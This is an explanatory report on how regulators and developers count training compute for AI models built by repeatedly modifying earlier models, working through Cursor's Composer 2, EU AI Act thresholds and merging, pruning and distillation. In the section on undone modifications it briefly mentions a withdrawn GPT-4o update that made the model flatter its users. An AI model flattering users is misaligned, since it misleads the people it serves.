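# Baselines for Counting Training Compute When AI Models Are Repeatedly Modified

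## Training compute, thresholds and models built from other models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Several laws set compute thresholds to identify models that need closer attention. A developer whose model passes a threshold takes on duties such as testing the model for dangers and notifying a regulator. When one company trains a model from scratch, the total is the compute that company used. Most developers now start from an existing model, often someone else's, so the total depends on how much of the earlier training they count.

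The software company Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, developed Kimi K2.5 and published its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download. A rough estimate from the model's size and training data puts its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU AI Act's main threshold of 10^25. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If both figures hold, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to about 2.3 × 10^25.

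Both of those larger figures are above 10^25, so the choice between them matters little for Composer 2. With a lighter retraining, it could determine whether a model exceeds the limit. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The sum is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the limit, though neither company used that much. Someone has to decide whether the total recorded for the second model includes the first company's operations.

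### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input text into a prediction. Training changes those numbers in small steps. In each step, the computer feeds in some text, cut into word-sized pieces called tokens, and the model predicts what comes next (the forward pass). The computer then works out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

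Pre-training repeats this over a very large and varied body of data, and gives the model its general knowledge. A large pre-training run from scratch produces an original model. Any later change to the weights is a modification, and a sequence of models, each made by modifying the one before, is a chain. Composer 2 is the last model in a chain of at least three. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot first pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make Kimi K2.5. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, so its "base model" was already a modification.

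Cursor's own work, which the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, went through the other common stages:

- **Continued pre-training** uses the same method as pre-training, on new and often narrower data. Cursor used a mix dominated by computer code.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Cursor's was a short phase on selected coding tasks.
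- **Reinforcement learning** has the model attempt tasks and rewards good attempts. Cursor's system picked a coding problem, ran a group of attempts at it, scored them on qualities such as correctness and brevity, and adjusted the weights towards what had scored well. The attempts themselves take computation, on top of the updates.

Compute used in one training stage can improve the results of a later one. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This dependence between stages, which may take place at different companies, is a large part of why it is hard to say which compute counts toward a given model.

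### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP total measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second, the figure chip makers quote, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute used to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at full speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

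Developers estimate the number of operations rather than counting them one by one. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the two standard methods. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

One method works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

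Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single step. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. The annex applies the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

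6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Another model in the annex has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23.

The Commission offers this formula for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. The common adaptation is to count only these active parameters. With 30 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate used above for Kimi K2.5. This estimate is rough because it leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it treats every token as if it had passed through the language model, although some of the later training went into a separate image component. The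 choice of P matters far more than these details. Using all 1.04 trillion parameters would give 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times as much, because it would count operations that mostly never took place.

The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they actually reached, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation:

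(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP

This method suits reinforcement learning better because it counts all the computation the chips did, including generating the model's attempts. Its weakness is that the result depends on utilisation (U). The same chip-hours would yield a fifth less compute at 40% utilisation than at 50%.

Developers may use either method, or another, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. This margin is wide for a model near a threshold. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the margin.

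### Why regulators count compute, and where it misleads

Thresholds use training compute mainly because it tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as pre-training compute increases, a relationship known as a scaling law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, cites data on 231 language models that follow this pattern. Lower error tends to bring broader abilities, and with them more ways to cause harm.

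Other measures, such as tests of what a model can do, track danger more closely than training compute does, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can work out compute before training because they have to reserve the chips in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will pass a threshold. Outsiders can also check the figure in principle, because a cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many ran and for how long without reading the customer's code or data. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small developers and most university groups.

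The Commission acknowledges the standard reservation that compute is an imperfect proxy. Compute can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may only be able to transcribe speech. Meanwhile, better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that equates this progress to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, 10^25 FLOP would achieve what had taken 1.6 × 10^26 at the start, so models at a fixed threshold would become steadily more capable. Erben and colleagues also note that compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks better than its result on any single one, and a regulator may well be worried about a single task, such as help with a weapon.

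Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine, and other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act broadly works this way. The developer of a model above the EU's higher threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

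The main thresholds are these:

- **10^23 FLOP (EU):** the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model.
- **10^25 FLOP (EU):** the AI Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which brings it into the class "with systemic risk".
- **10^26 operations (California):** the threshold for a "frontier model" in the state's 2025 law on frontier AI.

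Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 left the existing duties on general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The level of the second threshold is still debated. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 because, in their view, the lower figure covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

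### Why one number per model is no longer enough

Estimates of training compute usually covered only the final pre-training run, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators also count only that run. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out barely changed the total. Measuring every instance of fine-tuning also seemed impractical, because developers, often at other companies, fine-tuned the same model repeatedly. The recommendation was sensible given the evidence available at the time.

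The share has since risen well above 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used about 20% of its compute for training after the pre-training stage, according to Erben and colleagues. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since Cursor's appears to include continued pre-training. But a rule that counted only the original pre-training run would miss most of the compute used to train Composer 2.5. If Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes up the remaining 15%, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

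Developers also change their models far more often. Cursor retrains Composer using its users' reactions as rewards, and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. At that rate, it would release about 1,750 versions in a year, each with slightly different weights and each made with a tiny amount of compute. A regulator could count them as one model or as 1,750. Erben and colleagues list frequent updates among the reasons it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Their examples came from OpenAI, well before any developer was releasing several versions a day.

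Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5, whose weights are open. Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, and that compute contributes to both Composer models and to anything other developers build from the same weights. Adding it to every derived model's total counts the same compute many times, but leaving it out makes a capable model look as though it took almost no compute to train. The later developer also may not know the figure. Cursor can read its own training logs, but it has to rely on Moonshot to publish or share the compute used for Kimi K2.5.

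A rule that counts compute therefore needs a baseline, the model or amount of compute against which it measures a modification. For today's version of Composer, the baseline could be the original Kimi K2, the version from five hours ago, the last version that anyone formally tested, or zero, with only Cursor's own operations counted.

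## The possible baselines, compared on one chain of models

Suppose company A trains an original model with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate for Kimi K2.5, and publishes the weights. Company B modifies the model with another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its own version. Company C then modifies B's model, and company D modifies C's, each using the same amount of compute as B and publishing the result. The four companies have no dealings with one another. Depending on how a rule counts compute, the first company to have obligations to a regulator is C or D, or none of the four has any.

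In the formulas below, C₀ is the training compute of the original model, and M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ are the compute of each modification in order. The fixed limit is 10^25 FLOP. The relative limit is one third, the share above which the European Commission generally treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model. "Provider" is the AI Act's term for the company that carries the legal duties.

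- **Cumulative total:** C₀ + M₁ + … + Mₙ > 10^25. Everything that went into the model counts, whoever spent it.
- **Aggregated modifications against the original:** (M₁ + … + Mₙ) ÷ C₀ > 1/3.
- **Single modification against the original:** Mₙ ÷ C₀ > 1/3.
- **Single modification against the previous version:** Mₙ ÷ (C₀ + M₁ + … + Mₙ₋₁) > 1/3.
- **Own compute:** whatever one developer spent itself, anywhere in the chain, > 10^25.

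Applied to the example, they give these results:

| Rule | B's model | C's model | D's model | Who first exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total | 7.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 | D |
| Aggregated modifications ÷ original | 30% | 60% | 90% | C |
| Single modification ÷ original | 30% | 30% | 30% | nobody |
| Single modification ÷ previous version | 30% | 23% | 19% | nobody |
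| Own compute | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | nobody |

The one-third trigger fires only if someone adds up the modifications, and then it fires at C, while the total is still below 10^25. Under the last three rules, nobody in the chain has a duty, although D's model took nearly twice as much total compute to train as A's.

The modifications all use the same amount of compute, but they fall from 30% to 19% of the previous version's compute because each one adds to the total used as the next baseline. The choice of baseline is therefore important late in a chain. If D had used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, its modification would be 42% of the compute for A's model but only 26% of the compute for C's. The Commission compares a modification with "the original model", which for D could mean either A's model, which began the chain, or C's, which D modified.

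The own-compute result depends on who made the modifications. If A had made all three, its own compute would equal the cumulative total and would pass 10^25 at the last step. If B had made all three, it would have used 5.4 × 10^24 and would not have passed any threshold.

### How far a chain can grow

If every developer stays just below one third, a previous-version baseline allows each modification to multiply the total by almost 4/3, so after n modifications the total approaches C₀ × (4/3)^n. Eight modifications give a factor of 9.99, which takes the example from 6.0 × 10^24 to about 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit on each modification also grows, from 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the first to 1.5 × 10^25 for the eighth. The eighth alone could therefore use two and a half times the original model's compute and exceed the EU's threshold.

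If a rule measures each modification separately against the original model, the allowance stays at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP per step. Total compute then grows linearly, reaching C₀ × (1 + n/3) after n steps, and takes 27 steps to increase tenfold. This growth is slower but still has no ceiling. If the rule instead adds the modifications together and measures their sum against the original, that sum must stay below C₀/3, so total compute cannot exceed 4/3 of C₀, or 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP here, however many steps there are.

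A cumulative limit also caps total compute, but how much that total can grow depends on the starting point. The total for this original model could grow by a factor of 1.67 before reaching 10^25 FLOP. The total for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could grow tenfold, and a model already over the limit could not be trained further. Under the own-compute rule, each new developer gets a separate allowance of 10^25 FLOP.

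A lower trigger slows compounding but doesn't stop it. With a previous-version baseline, a tenfold increase in compute takes 17 steps at a 15% trigger instead of eight. If each of Cursor's roughly 1,750 versions a year added 0.1% to the compute in the one before, the total would grow 5.7-fold in a year without any single step coming near a trigger.

How much this growth matters depends on how much the extra compute improves the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a scaling law in which prediction error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Under that law, increasing compute by a third lowers the error by about 4%, and eight such increases in a row lower it by 29%. The law describes pre-training, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of later modifications.

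### The case for the original-model baseline

One premise is that a model's risk depends on its capabilities, not its history. Pistillo and Villalobos argue on grounds of fairness that regulators should treat equally capable models equally, whatever technique produced them. They describe a developer that has a model below a threshold and wants a better one. Training the better model from scratch would put it over the threshold. Training the old model further, with an amount of compute that is itself below the threshold, might give the developer a similar model and no duties. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) take a related view in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service. They argue that the test for a new model should be the same whether a company altered the model before release or the model kept learning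 in use.

This premise is hard to dispute, but it supports using the cumulative total. A ratio to the original measures how much a model has changed, not how capable it is. If someone doubles the compute in a model that took 10^22 FLOP, the increase is 100%, but the model is still tiny by current standards. A 10% addition to a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP adds two hundred times as much compute, yet falls below the one-third trigger.

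The ratio rests on another premise, that gradual change should not escape notice. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the policy organisation The Future Society, provides evidence that gradual change is substantial. It covers 143 update notes that five large developers published between October 2023 and January 2025. Updated models scored on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions than at first release, and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. The Future Society also judged that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, but that figure is weaker evidence because it includes updates that only added a feature or made a model available in more places.

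Both premises assume that compute spent at different steps adds up to greater general capability. Often it does, as in Cursor's experiment with continued pre-training, but many modifications add almost nothing. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore object to an unqualified cumulative count, which would include the training that makes a model follow its users' preferences and tens of thousands of minor adaptations. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the total only once it exceeds 15% of the original model's training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". In the example, B's modification already exceeds 15%, so all the later totals count and D still crosses 10^25.

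The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gave a more practical reason in a draft of its guidelines, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025). Under the draft, a company that modified a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would take on the duties for systemic risk if the original model's compute and the company's own together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model for systemic risk, because the original provider had no duty to. I see no flaw in that argument as applied to the example.

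A, B and C all stayed below 10^25, so D's model is the first in the chain that anyone would have to test. A rule that ignored inherited compute would not require even that test. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, support the draft test because it stops companies from avoiding the duties by spreading development over several firms.

### The case for the previous-version baseline

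The opposing case starts from the principle that people should answer for what they do. A recital of the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to its own modification, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) recommends duties in proportion to the change. For example, a modifier might extend the original developer's documentation instead of writing its own.

This is a good argument about how much work a modifier should have to do, but not about when the modifier should have to do it. A law could count the whole chain's compute when deciding whether D has duties, and still require D to document only D's changes. Risk assessment is harder to divide. Hacker and Holweg describe a modified model's output as the joint product of the original developer and the modifier, and the AI Office draft accordingly required a fresh assessment of the whole modified model.

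Ease of measurement is an argument for the own-compute rule, or for a fixed allowance per modification. D can read its own contribution, M₃, from its logs, and the own-compute rule requires no other figure. The original-model baseline for a single modification also requires A's figure. The previous-version baseline requires figures from A, B and C, because it divides M₃ by C₀ + M₁ + M₂. The European Commission uses a fixed allowance as a fallback when a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute.

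The premise is more plausible for tests than for compute. D has C's weights and can run the same tests before and after its own training, but A's model may no longer be available.

The Commission argues for a relative limit on grounds of equal treatment. Training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed allowance would be stricter on large models. A ratio avoids this. Training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a modification leaves P unchanged, 6 and P cancel, and the ratio of compute becomes a ratio of training tokens. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, a limit of one third is 10 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size. This argument supports ratios in general but gives no reason to prefer the previous version over the original as the baseline.

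The most persuasive premise is that a firm making a tiny, late change to a model should not bear the whole compliance burden. Many firms modify models, and they are often small. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs are hardest on small firms, which may also know little about how the model they started from was made.

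However, a change that uses very little compute can still have a large effect. The same paper cites research on techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of those techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. All five rules would usually miss such a change, so counting compute has this weakness whichever baseline a regulator picks.

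### Four difficult chains

**A trivial last step.** Suppose a model in the chain has a cumulative total of 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, and a small software firm fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% more. The cumulative total is now just over 10^25 FLOP, so the firm is the first in the chain to have any obligations. Adding the modifications together and comparing them with the original model also puts the firm over the threshold, along with everyone who modifies the model afterwards, because earlier modifications already amount to about two thirds of the original's compute. The 15% filter that Pistillo and Villalobos propose has the same effect, since it also adds modifications together. Only the rules that count a single modification or a single developer's compute exempt the firm.

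If risk depends on the model itself, that justifies assessing a model of roughly this size but not singling out this firm, because the model was almost the same before the firm modified it. Lawmakers can decide separately who should do the assessment, and they could give a minor contributor a lighter duty, such as registering the model. The AI Office draft protected some small firms in another way, by applying its summed test only to a modifier that "knows or can reasonably be expected to know" the original model's compute. This is fair to a firm that can't find out the figure, but it also gives firms a reason not to ask for it.

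**A modification later undone.** The simplest way to undo a change is to go back to a saved copy. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users. If D goes back to B's weights, C's compute drops out of the count because D's model no longer descends from C's.

D could instead train C's changes away. If that takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total reaches 1.14 × 10^25 for a model that behaves much like B's, which took 7.8 × 10^24. Summed compute cannot reflect a reversal because it only increases, but test scores can. If a skill rises from 50 points to 60 and then falls back to 50, a previous-version baseline shows two changes of ten points and an original-model baseline shows none. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that successive changes add up to the overall distance only when they do not reverse one another. A regulator still has some reason to be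 cautious about a skill that seems to have gone. Research has shown that cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact, so training that suppresses a skill may be just as easy to undo.

If the three companies are unrelated, aggregation puts a duty on C but not on B, even though each used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only because C modified the model after B did. This is awkward for anyone who thinks companies should answer for their own actions. But if the rule exempts every company for that reason, the chain produces a model with a total of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP that nobody had to assess.

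One compromise is to add up each company's own modifications but not those of different companies. A single company that made all three modifications would then pass the one-third limit with its second, while three unrelated companies that made one each would never pass it. This would stop a company from staying under the limit by dividing its own work, but modifications by different companies could still together exceed the limit without any one company passing it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission has not specified whether one modifier's changes over time add up in this way, and advises modifiers to keep a running total.

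The answer is different again if A makes the modifications. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), earlier working documents also applied a one-third test to the original provider, but the final guidelines appear to have dropped it. The European Commission now treats everything A does after the large pre-training run as work on the same model. A must track its cumulative training compute and notify the Commission when the total reaches 10^25 FLOP. The same final weights can therefore lead to different duties depending on which company did the training.

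Suppose the chain continues for ten years, with a modification of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP each year. By the end, the modifications add up to 300% of the original model's compute. The aggregated trigger is met in the second year and stays met from then on, so it no longer distinguishes major modifications from minor ones. The tenth modification is about 8% of the previous version's total compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after every part has been replaced, and conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

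Compute comparisons also become more misleading as the original model ages. If better algorithms kept doubling the effectiveness of compute every nine months, it would grow about 10,000-fold in ten years. A modification with 1% of the original model's compute could then achieve what would have taken 100 times that model's compute when A trained it. All five rules count old and new operations equally, but the problem is worst for a ratio whose divisor never changes.

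### The last-assessed baseline

A last-assessed baseline keeps aggregation but moves the starting point forward whenever someone formally tests the model:

(modifications since the last assessment) ÷ (total compute of the model at that assessment) > 1/3

If A's model had been assessed, B's modification would bring the ratio to 30% and C's would bring it to 60%, so C's model would need a new assessment. The count would then restart with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP as the baseline. D's modification is 19% of that, so D's model would not need another assessment yet.

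A chain can still grow by a factor of (4/3)^n under this rule, but n now counts assessments instead of modifications. A tenfold increase would involve about eight assessments, however finely developers divided the steps. The rule is a workable compromise for a model that changes every few hours. If each of 1,750 yearly versions added 0.1% to training compute, an assessment would be due after every 288 versions, or about every 60 days. A previous-version baseline would never require an assessment, while testing every version would require 1,750 a year.

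The European Commission already uses a baseline of this kind in one procedure. When it accepts a provider's argument that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* describes a version for modifiers, built on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A modifier would be regulated only if its changes took the model outside the conditions of the original developer's safety case. The original developer could leave a margin for likely modifications, but this would be difficult to set because Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

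The rule also needs a first assessment. In the example, A had no duty to carry one out, so a regulator would have to use the original model or the cumulative total instead. A superficial assessment resets the count just as a thorough one does, so a developer could schedule an easy one shortly before a large change. Assessors could also miss a gradual increase if they check only whether a model is much riskier than last time, because they may find no large change at any of the eight assessments on the way to a tenfold increase. They can avoid this by judging each version against a fixed standard of acceptable risk.

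The rule also doesn't help with sudden changes that take little compute, such as the GPT-4o update. The Future Society would instead base the assessment on the kind of update. An update that expands a model's capabilities would need a full assessment, while a minor improvement would need a simplified one or none. Someone would have to classify each update correctly before its effects are known, whereas counting compute requires only a log and the date of the last assessment.

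## What compute a model inherits from earlier models

The comparison of companies A to D took each company's compute figure as given, but a developer first has to decide what to count. Suppose B trained its version partly on text generated by a much larger model. B could report only the compute for its own training, add the compute used to generate the text, or add the larger model's training compute as well. If the larger model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, counting that training would put B over the EU's 10^25 threshold, although B used only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training.

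### What the EU counts

The AI Act has the most detailed answer. Recital 111 defines cumulative compute as covering the activities that developers intend to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

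According to the annex, a developer should count:

- operations that directly contribute to updating the model's weights
- the training behind any existing weights that it reuses, averages or merges
- the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples (if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100).

It need not count:

- the training of parent models used in distillation
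- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning
- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations
- research that helps only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments
- repeated calculations that only save memory.

This broad count is for deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Generating private synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but apparently not towards the 10^23 threshold.

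Leaving experiments out of the count excludes a large amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their research compute to try out ideas, generate data and train models they never release. The industry's guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, also leaves out discarded versions, because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them.

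Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. They argue that developers can exploit a narrow count by moving work outside it. That is a real risk, but a count that includes failures would give two identical models different totals if one developer had made more mistakes. For a threshold meant to predict capability, the Commission's exclusion of failures is the better choice.

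A similar question is whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skimp on them. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. The Commission's list also counts safety training, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because it changes the weights. It doesn't count safety evaluations.

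### A test for techniques that nobody has listed

Developers invent training techniques faster than regulators can list them. Erben and colleagues therefore propose a framework that is "inclusionary by default": a computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model counts unless clear criteria exclude it. For a doubtful technique, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
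2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts. The second question is about reuse. The compute used to make training signals counts toward a model if the signals fit only that model. A developer can use a general dataset to train any number of models, so the compute used to make it does not count toward any one of them.

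Erben and colleagues try the test on Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one stage of its training, several models answered a set of prompts, another model graded the answers, and the developers paired good answers with bad ones. Other developers could reuse those pairs, so the compute used to produce them does not count. The developers then calculated how likely an earlier version of Tülu was to give each answer. Those figures are useless for any other model, so the calculation counts, as does the training that followed. These two steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

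To avoid tracking such small amounts, the framework lets a developer skip detailed records for operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. A developer that left out the full 20% could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 10^25. Developers would also estimate compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's design, and use the geometric mean. If the two methods gave 1.12 × 10^25 and 8.0 × 10^24, the official figure would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold.

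### Copied and merged weights

Copying weights is the simplest case. When B starts from A's model, B inherits all the compute used to train that model, which is why B's cumulative total is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI follows the same convention in its public database. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that a model's training compute includes the compute used to pre-train any base model, and that fine-tuning compute also has its own column. Of the 3,731 models in the database, Epoch AI lists a base model for 709 and fine-tuning compute for only 260.

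Casper and colleagues would make a large exception for the compute behind open resources that a developer gets for free, partly because records of where open models and data came from are often inconsistent. They also argue that such resources already give everyone a minimum level of capability without effort. Since A published its weights, B would count only its own 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To stop a company from releasing a half-finished model just to drop it from the count, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for instance within six months.

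For a chain of open models, this exemption amounts to the own-compute rule. The argument about a minimum level of capability is good as long as someone has assessed the open model. In the example nobody has, and B, C and D each raise that minimum unchecked.

Merging is harder because two models may share part of their history. Suppose B and another company each use 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to modify A's model, and a third company averages the two sets of weights. If the third company counts A's training once, the total is (6.0 + 1.8 + 1.8) × 10^24 = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it adds the two models' totals, it counts A's training twice and gets 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

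The Commission says to include the compute used to produce the combined weights, but does not address how to count an ancestor that the merged models share. Erben and colleagues would count the ancestor's compute once, which must be right, because A's computers performed those operations only once. The same problem arises when developers average several saved copies from a single training run, as they commonly do. Adding up the compute for copies saved 80%, 90% and 100% of the way through A's run would give 1.62 × 10^25 FLOP, although the run took only 6.0 × 10^24. A merged model's total should therefore include each training run in its ancestry once.

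Models trained separately have no shared training run to subtract. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from three such models that took 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP each. The Commission's rule counts all three, for a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already had. They accept that a developer could hide compute this way, and say that regulators may need to reconsider if it happens. But when a developer averages models that specialise in different data, Erben and colleagues would add up all the distinct training. This difference is hard to justify, since the argument about pooled abilities applies to both methods. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is closer to the Commission's rule. If a developer combines separate models and then trains them together, the guidance treats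 the result as one model and counts all the compute.

### Pruned and enlarged models

Pruning removes the parts of a model that contribute least, and further training then recovers some of the lost performance. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 3.3 × 10^13, or about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer then prunes it to 10 billion parameters and retrains it on 1 trillion tokens, the retraining takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

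The annex doesn't mention pruning, but the surviving weights are existing weights that the developer reuses, so the small model inherits the full 2.0 × 10^25. It has a slightly higher total than the large model, although it is probably less capable. The developer could still contest the classification, so the result is more an inconvenience than a serious flaw.

In model expansion, a developer uses a trained model's weights to fill part of a larger model, then trains the new part. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It then adds another 50 billion parameters and trains them on 10 trillion more tokens, keeping the old weights fixed.

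Fixed parameters need about four operations per token instead of six, because the computer still passes signals through them but doesn't work out how to change them. The new training therefore costs:

(4 × 50 billion + 6 × 50 billion) × 10 trillion = 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Neither stage reaches 10^25, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^25. EU developers must add them, so the larger model crosses the threshold.

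### Distilled models

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The student may train on text the teacher wrote, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce its outputs, and to train the teacher.

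Researchers usually count the first two. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which trains small models to work out which person or thing a name refers to, uses this formula:

C = 6 × N_s × D + 2 × N_t × D + 2 × N_s × D_gen

N_s and N_t are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, D is the number of training tokens, and D_gen is the number of tokens the student generates. The terms with a coefficient of 2 cover only forward passes, and no term covers the teacher's own training.

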